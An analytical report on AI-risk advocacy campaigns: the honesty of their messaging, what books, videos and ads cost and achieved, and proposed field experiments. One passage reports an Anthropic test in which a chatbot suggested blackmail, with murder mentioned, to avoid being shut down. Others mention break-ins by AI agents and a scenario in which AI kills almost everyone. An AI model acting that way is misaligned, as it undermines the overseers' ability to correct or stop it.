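Campaigners can start with a smaller concern without lying, as long as they hold that concern. A doctor who is mainly worried about a patient's heart can truthfully begin with the breathlessness that brought the patient in. But campaigners can still mislead people about how common a harm is, what a proposed law would do, or why their campaign exists.

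The Seismic researchers explain that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can think of an example, so a death like Raine's may seem more common than it is. They then recommend using suicide stories, partly because such stories are vivid. A campaign that relies on this mistake misleads people even if every story is true. It could avoid this by giving the number of known cases alongside the story.

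A campaign can also mislead people about what its proposal would do. Testing chatbots before release could protect children, so a group worried about extinction can honestly recommend it to parents. But halting the training of more powerful models would leave today's chatbots in use, so the group could not honestly claim that a halt would make those chatbots safe. PauseAI's message that existing harms will get worse is easier to defend, because a pause could delay the worse harms.

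People may also feel deceived if they later discover a campaign's main purpose. MIRI avoids this by stating the purpose of AI StopWatch openly. The Seismic researchers have published their reasoning too, though a parent who sees an advertisement about chatbots is unlikely to read it. The political groups that campaigned on healthcare or corruption to influence AI policy were much less open. Critics have already searched the field's funding for hidden motives, so a group that conceals its aim could lose the trust it was trying to protect.

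Blunt speech can mislead people as well. MIRI's leaders write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. They honestly believe this, but someone who hears only MIRI could think that most scientists are equally certain. MIRI could say that it is confident but that other experts' estimates vary widely. It would lose little, since even a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be alarming.

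### What evidence would settle the dispute

The Seismic researchers' best argument against MIRI is that a complete and honest warning achieves nothing if people don't act on it. MIRI's best reply is that a popular movement could win laws that do nothing to prevent extinction. To choose between the strategies, a campaigner needs to know how many people each message recruits and how many of those recruits later support rules to prevent catastrophe.

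Suppose a group sends one message about extinction and another about children's safety to 100,000 households each. The extinction message recruits 500 people, and 60 per cent of them later write to a legislator in favour of limits on the most powerful systems. The children's safety message recruits 2,000 people, and 10 per cent of them do the same. The extinction message produces 300 letters and the other 200, although it recruits only a quarter as many people. The children's safety message would produce more letters if over 15 per cent of its recruits wrote. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones.

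A field experiment could compare the two approaches. A group could randomly assign districts to receive a message about extinction, a message about children, a message that starts with children and moves on to extinction, or no message. Several months later, it would ask everyone it had recruited to write in support of two bills, one on chatbots and children and the other on the most powerful systems. Legislators' offices could count the letters, so the result would not depend on what people said they would do.

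The experiment could also test whether a group gains anything by hiding its main concern. Before asking for the letters, the group would take a random half of the people it had recruited through children's safety and tell them that it worries most about extinction. If they were as willing to write as the others, the group could be open about its purpose without losing support. If many of them left, the group would know that their support had depended on not being told.

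## What have books, advertising and video achieved for their cost?

None of the main publicity campaigns of 2025 and 2026 appears to have included a controlled trial. The organisers can say what they spent, and sometimes how many people watched a video, but nobody has published figures on how many people changed their minds or acted as a result. The campaigns also had different aims. MIRI's leaders wanted readers to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the Future of Life Institute used its advertisements to ask viewers to support regulation, without mentioning extinction.

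### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Little, Brown, a large commercial publisher, released Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on 16 September 2025. MIRI's communications team of about seven people, including the two authors, prepared the launch. According to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book non-fiction list, and eighth among hardcovers.

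The list ranks books by weekly sales without giving the number of copies sold. A reader of the same post doubted that the ranking meant much, because the book had few reviews on Amazon. The book reportedly had about 5,000 pre-orders some time before publication. Even if it had sold 100,000 copies in the United States, that would be one copy for every 2,700 adults. Most people who encountered its argument must therefore have done so through interviews, reviews and other people's videos. In its December newsletter, MIRI (2025) called the launch a success and listed interviews with CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS, among others. MIRI says these appearances drew millions of views.

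Reviewers disagreed sharply. In the *Guardian*, David Shariatmadari said that anyone who cares about the future should read the book. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual, and in *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker wrote that it makes no scientific case based on evidence. People close to the field also criticised it. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier wrote that roughly the first two-thirds retells a story that had circulated on mailing lists and blogs mostly between 2005 and 2008, and she found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier work. The Japanese critic yomoyomo (2026) was sent an advance copy despite having long been unsympathetic to warnings of doom, and in *触媒としての人工知能* thought the reasoning could not be dismissed out of hand.

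MIRI has published no separate budget for the book, but says that producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned. In 2025, the year the book came out, MIRI spent about $7.1 million on all its work, so the book cost less than that in that year. This total was within the range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million that MIRI spent each year from 2019 to 2024, which suggests that it paid for the book mostly by moving staff and money from other work.

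MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence, but it cited some signs of progress, including more productive meetings with policymakers and conversations in which friends and strangers seemed more aware of the danger. When a reader of MIRI's fundraising appeal asked which of its projects had succeeded and how MIRI knew, an employee replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk" but gave no measurement. A year after publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reported in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress. They also gave away 1,000 electronic copies.

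Scott Alexander observed in *Book Review* that MIRI and its more moderate critics each believe their own message also works better as publicity. The book could have helped settle this if someone had surveyed readers before they read it and again some months later.

The book probably brought more attention to Yudkowsky and Soares than to MIRI, and sometimes it brought attention to none of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) mentions the book twice without naming MIRI or either author.

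### *AI 2027* and its video

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story of how companies might build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published it free online in April 2025. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone, and in the other, people slow down and keep control. Kokotajlo's employer, a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project, reported on its blog that almost a million people had visited the page within a few weeks. Nobody appears to have published what the scenario cost or how many visitors finished it. Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

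In March 2026 Kokotajlo appeared with Yudkowsky and Soares in a video by Senator Bernie Sanders. Yudkowsky told Sanders the outcome would be that everyone dies. Kokotajlo compared it to how people have driven species to extinction by destroying their habitat, without meaning to kill them.

This coverage rarely mentions the AI Futures Project. yomoyomo introduces Daniel Kokotajlo as a co-author of *AI 2027*, and The Philadelphia Inquirer introduces him as a former OpenAI employee.

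In July 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours dramatised the scenario in a video on its new YouTube channel, AI in Context. The video cost about $126,000, including $75,000 of staff time, and has had several million views, so each view cost a few cents at most. 80,000 Hours was almost unknown to the American public earlier that year, and the video may not have changed this. Marcus Abramovitch, who compared AI safety channels that September, asked people in San Francisco to name some. Those who thought of AI in Context often gave only the first name of its presenter, Aric Floyd.

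### Independent creators and paid sponsorships

ControlAI, a campaign group, has made its own videos and paid for a place in other people's. The videos on its own channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

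ControlAI paid to reach audiences that video creators had spent years building. It hasn't published the price, so outsiders can't calculate the cost per view. Viewers also know and trust the creator, who may not share the sponsor's opinion. Hank Green, who did the *SciShow* sponsorship, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", although he took the opposing view seriously. Sponsored videos normally name their sponsor, and a survey of *SciShow* viewers could show how many remembered ControlAI.

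Other groups support creators directly. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since starting its digital media programme in 2025, and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60 per cent of their output to be about AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, makes TikTok videos mostly about AI and jobs. About 70 per cent of her audience are women, and she has followers in Britain, the United States and East Africa who might not otherwise hear from AI safety groups.

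A video's title can greatly affect how many people watch it. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Viewers may have clicked because of the word "murder" without learning that the events took place in a test.

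### *The AI Doc*

Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc* follows the director as he investigates the dangers of AI while expecting a child. According to *MIRI Newsletter #125*, the Sundance and SXSW festivals both selected it, and its producers include Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Two MIRI staff gave interviews, but MIRI had no other part in making the film.

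The trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by April 2026, but that is a poor guide to the film's audience, because a trailer lasts a few minutes and film companies usually pay to promote it. Still, a film like this is very cheap publicity for a research group. MIRI gave up some staff time, and the producers bore the cost and the risk. However, MIRI had no control over what Roher kept or whether viewers would notice where an interviewee worked.

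### "Protect What's Human"

The Future of Life Institute launched this advertising campaign on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. News reports gave its cost as $8 million, but Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote only that the institute "could spend up to $8 million", starting with hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars in each state. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) put North Carolina's share at $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements, or about 14 cents for each adult in the state.

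The two advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show children riding bicycles, farmers in wheat fields and carpenters at work. Combs reports that in one, the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. In the other, the narrator says that human hands built America, and the closing text is a call to "regulate AI". The reported scripts don't mention extinction. The institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, referred to risks "to the human race as a whole" in an interview with Cardinal & Pine, but far fewer people probably read it than saw the advertisements.

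The Future of Life Institute has published no measurement of the advertising campaign's effect. Its *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* places a notice about the campaign after a poll in which 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The poll measured agreement with the institute's principles and does not show whether the advertisements persuaded anyone.

American broadcasters must identify who paid for an advertisement, so viewers could have seen the institute's name on television, but they were probably more likely to remember the slogan than the name. The last column of the table gives a similar judgement for each campaign, because nobody has published a survey of what audiences remembered.

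| Campaign | Who ran or paid for it | Published cost | Published reach | What audiences probably noticed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | MIRI and a commercial publisher | More than the book earned | Seventh on a bestseller list; millions of interview views | The title and authors |
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | None | Almost a million visitors to the web page in the first few weeks | The title and Kokotajlo |
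| AI in Context's video | 80,000 Hours | $126,000 | Several million views | The presenter |
| Two sponsored videos | ControlAI | None | 1.6 million and 1.8 million views | The creators |
| *The AI Doc* | The film's producers | None from the groups interviewed | 5.8 million trailer views | The film and its director |
| Protect What's Human | Future of Life Institute | Up to $8 million | None | The slogan |

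### How much attention does a dollar buy?

The most detailed cost comparison covers only YouTube and similar video. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) took their model from GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. They estimated each channel's viewer minutes by multiplying its views by the length of its videos and by the share of a video that the average viewer watches, which they assumed was a third unless a creator gave them better data. They then multiplied the viewer minutes by three weights and divided by the cost.

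- The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence, money or talent for the work.
- The fidelity weight reflects how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. Robert Miles, one of the first people to make YouTube videos about AI safety, sets the standard at 1.
- The alignment weight runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how far the message matches what the person doing the rating wants viewers to hear.

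The best channels produced 150 to 300 of these weighted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen compared this with other ways of buying attention. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about 8. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which also comes to about 8 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen raised the Super Bowl figure to 24 because Americans are richer and more influential than the average person.

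The comparison slightly favours the channels, because Abramovitch and Chen compared the channels' weighted minutes with unweighted minutes for the first two alternatives. They also discussed basing the audience weight on income, which would have given the average American a weight of about 7, but used 3 for the Super Bowl. A weight of 7 would have more than doubled the Super Bowl advertisement's score but still left it well behind the best channels.

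#### What the weights do to the ranking

Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, disputed the data and weights that the comparison used for his clips. Its first version gave them 18 unweighted minutes per dollar. Trazzi's records showed 4.15 million minutes, and Abramovitch put the cost at about $26,000, including unpaid work, which gives about 160 minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch and Chen gave the clips an overall weight of 0.1, because they thought TikTok audiences were less valuable and short clips explained the subject poorly. That gives the clips a score of 16, which is worse than the Super Bowl. Trazzi answered that many of his viewers were over 35 and lived in rich countries, and that most of the viewing time came from clips longer than a minute. He set the weights at 3 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment, which multiply to about 1 and raise the score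 to about 160, among the best in the comparison.

Robert Miles's videos cost an estimated $1 million over ten years and were watched for 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen gave his audience a weight of 12, compared with 4 for the animated channel Rational Animations, partly because all of the roughly 50 people they asked named Miles as an AI safety YouTuber, and three said they worked in the field because of him. But Abramovitch found most of these people at a San Francisco workspace called Mox and at a local social event. Their answers are good evidence that Miles reaches potential researchers, but little evidence of whether he influences voters. A campaign group that wanted to persuade ordinary Americans could reasonably give the two audiences the same weight, which would cut Miles's score relative to Rational Animations by two-thirds.

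The alignment weight depends even more on the person using it. In Abramovitch and Chen's example, someone who most wants viewers to change careers might give a video calling for a pause in AI development half the weight of a video about careers. A PauseAI volunteer would reverse those weights.

Rational Animations came eighth with or without the weights, because it had spent about $4.4 million. The scores also depend on how income is treated. The podcast *Cognitive Revolution* cost about $750,000 over two years but earned $500,000 from sponsors and advertising, so Abramovitch and Chen counted only the remaining $250,000. Subtracting income makes sense for a donor deciding where to give, but if the podcast had broken even, its cost would have been zero and its score infinite.

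The larger problem is that viewing time doesn't show whether people changed their minds. Ten thousand people who each watch for one minute count the same as a thousand who each watch for ten, though the second group has probably learned more. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to the comparison, argues that viewer minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Abramovitch and Chen did not expect their figures to change funding much. However, Mox soon advertised a three-month fellowship for 20 creators by saying that each dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 minutes of attention.

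Getting people to read about AI risk is cheap. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people on Prolific to read an article about it in his pilot study. If 79 per cent of them became more concerned, as in his full sample, each person whose concern rose cost about $2. But this figure relies on what people reported straight after reading, and the cost per lasting change would be much higher if most of them had forgotten the article by the next day.

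### What the industry spends

AI companies and their investors spend far more than these groups. A public tracker recorded about $185 million of their political spending in the 2026 elections. That is 23 times the most that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on its advertisements, and almost 1,500 times the cost of the AI in Context video.

The two sides spent their money on different things, however. Most of the election advertising did not mention AI, so viewers did not hear an argument that extinction is unlikely. The money helped elect or defeat candidates, which can shape the law without changing what anyone thinks of AI. Product advertising is closer to an opposite message because it shows AI as useful and friendly. OpenAI's first Super Bowl advertisement, in February 2025, lasted 60 seconds. At $8 million for 30 seconds, it would have cost about $16 million, twice the institute's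 maximum for a whole campaign.

The industry's political groups have also attacked the people giving the warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs (political funds that can spend unlimited sums) backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. After somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the doomers' rhetoric. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This does not show that the book led to the attack, but a well-known book is easier to blame.

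Nobody has measured how much industry spending offsets the warnings. Public concern about AI rose while the industry was spending these sums. The industry's message may be unpersuasive, the spending may have had another aim, or concern might have risen even faster without it.

### What would one percentage point cost?

If an $8 million campaign alone raised awareness of existential risk by one percentage point among American adults, or about 2.7 million people, it would have cost about $3 for each newly aware person. The Existential Risk Observatory found that the share of people naming AI unprompted rose by 10 points between December 2025 and August 2026. The advertisements began during that period but may not have caused the whole rise. If they did, each newly aware person cost about 30 cents.

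There are reasons to doubt both figures. The advertisements did not mention extinction, so viewers had no particular reason to add AI to a list of things that could cause it. Events were also changing opinion. The Observatory's August survey followed the break-ins by AI agents, and a week of that news could have shifted opinion more than months of advertising.

The campaign also had no control group. The institute began in five states, several of which were considering AI laws, so their residents may already have been hearing more about AI than other Americans. Even a fair comparison between those states and the rest would need much more data than the Observatory has. The five states have about 24 million adults, or 9 per cent of the national total, so a survey of 300 Americans would include about 27 people from them.

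The cost per person also depends on the population chosen. If the institute had spent the full $8 million in the five states and raised awareness there by one point, it would have reached about 240,000 people at $33 each. It would have needed an 11-point rise to gain 2.7 million people from those states alone.

### A trial across media markets

Television companies divide the United States into 210 media markets, each made up of the counties that receive the same local stations. An organisation could test its advertisements by choosing 120 of these markets and sorting them into groups of three with similar populations, politics and news coverage of AI. In each group, it would randomly assign one market to receive advertisements about extinction, one to receive advertisements about children and work, and one to receive none.

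The organisation would survey a random sample of adults in every market before the advertisements began, and a different sample after they ended. It would first ask people to name possible causes of human extinction, without mentioning AI, then ask how concerned they were and whether they supported particular laws. Finally, it would ask whether they had seen advertisements about AI and who had paid for them, with an invented organisation among the choices. National news would affect all three kinds of market, so it would not spoil the comparison. The organisation would have to avoid publicising the campaign nationally while it ran, because people in the markets without advertisements would hear about it.

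Suppose the final survey should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 34 to 37 per cent in the share who name AI. If people's answers were independent, it would need 7.84 × (0.34 × 0.66 + 0.37 × 0.63) ÷ 0.03², or about 4,000 people, for each kind of market. But people in one market share local news and events, so their answers are similar, and a sample from a few places gives less information than one of the same size spread across the country. If half a per cent of the variation in answers lay between markets, a sample of 200 in each would need to be about twice as large overall, since 1 + 199 × 0.005 is about 2. That makes 8,000 people for each kind of market, or 24,000 in all, with 200 in each of the 120 markets. At $10 an interview, the survey would cost $240,000. An equally large survey beforehand would bring the total to $480,000, or 6 per cent of an $8 million budget.

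A trial of this size would probably miss a one-point rise. Detecting one would require about 35,000 people in each kind of market, even before allowing for neighbours being similar to each other. Interviewing more people in the same 120 markets would not be enough.

If the extinction advertisements worked, the organisation could calculate the cost of making each additional person aware. Suppose it spent $4 million in markets with 20 million adults, and awareness rose three percentage points more there than in markets without the advertisements. That would be 600,000 people, at about $6.70 each. The organisation should survey new samples three months later. If only half the rise remained, the cost would be about $13 for each person who still thought of AI.
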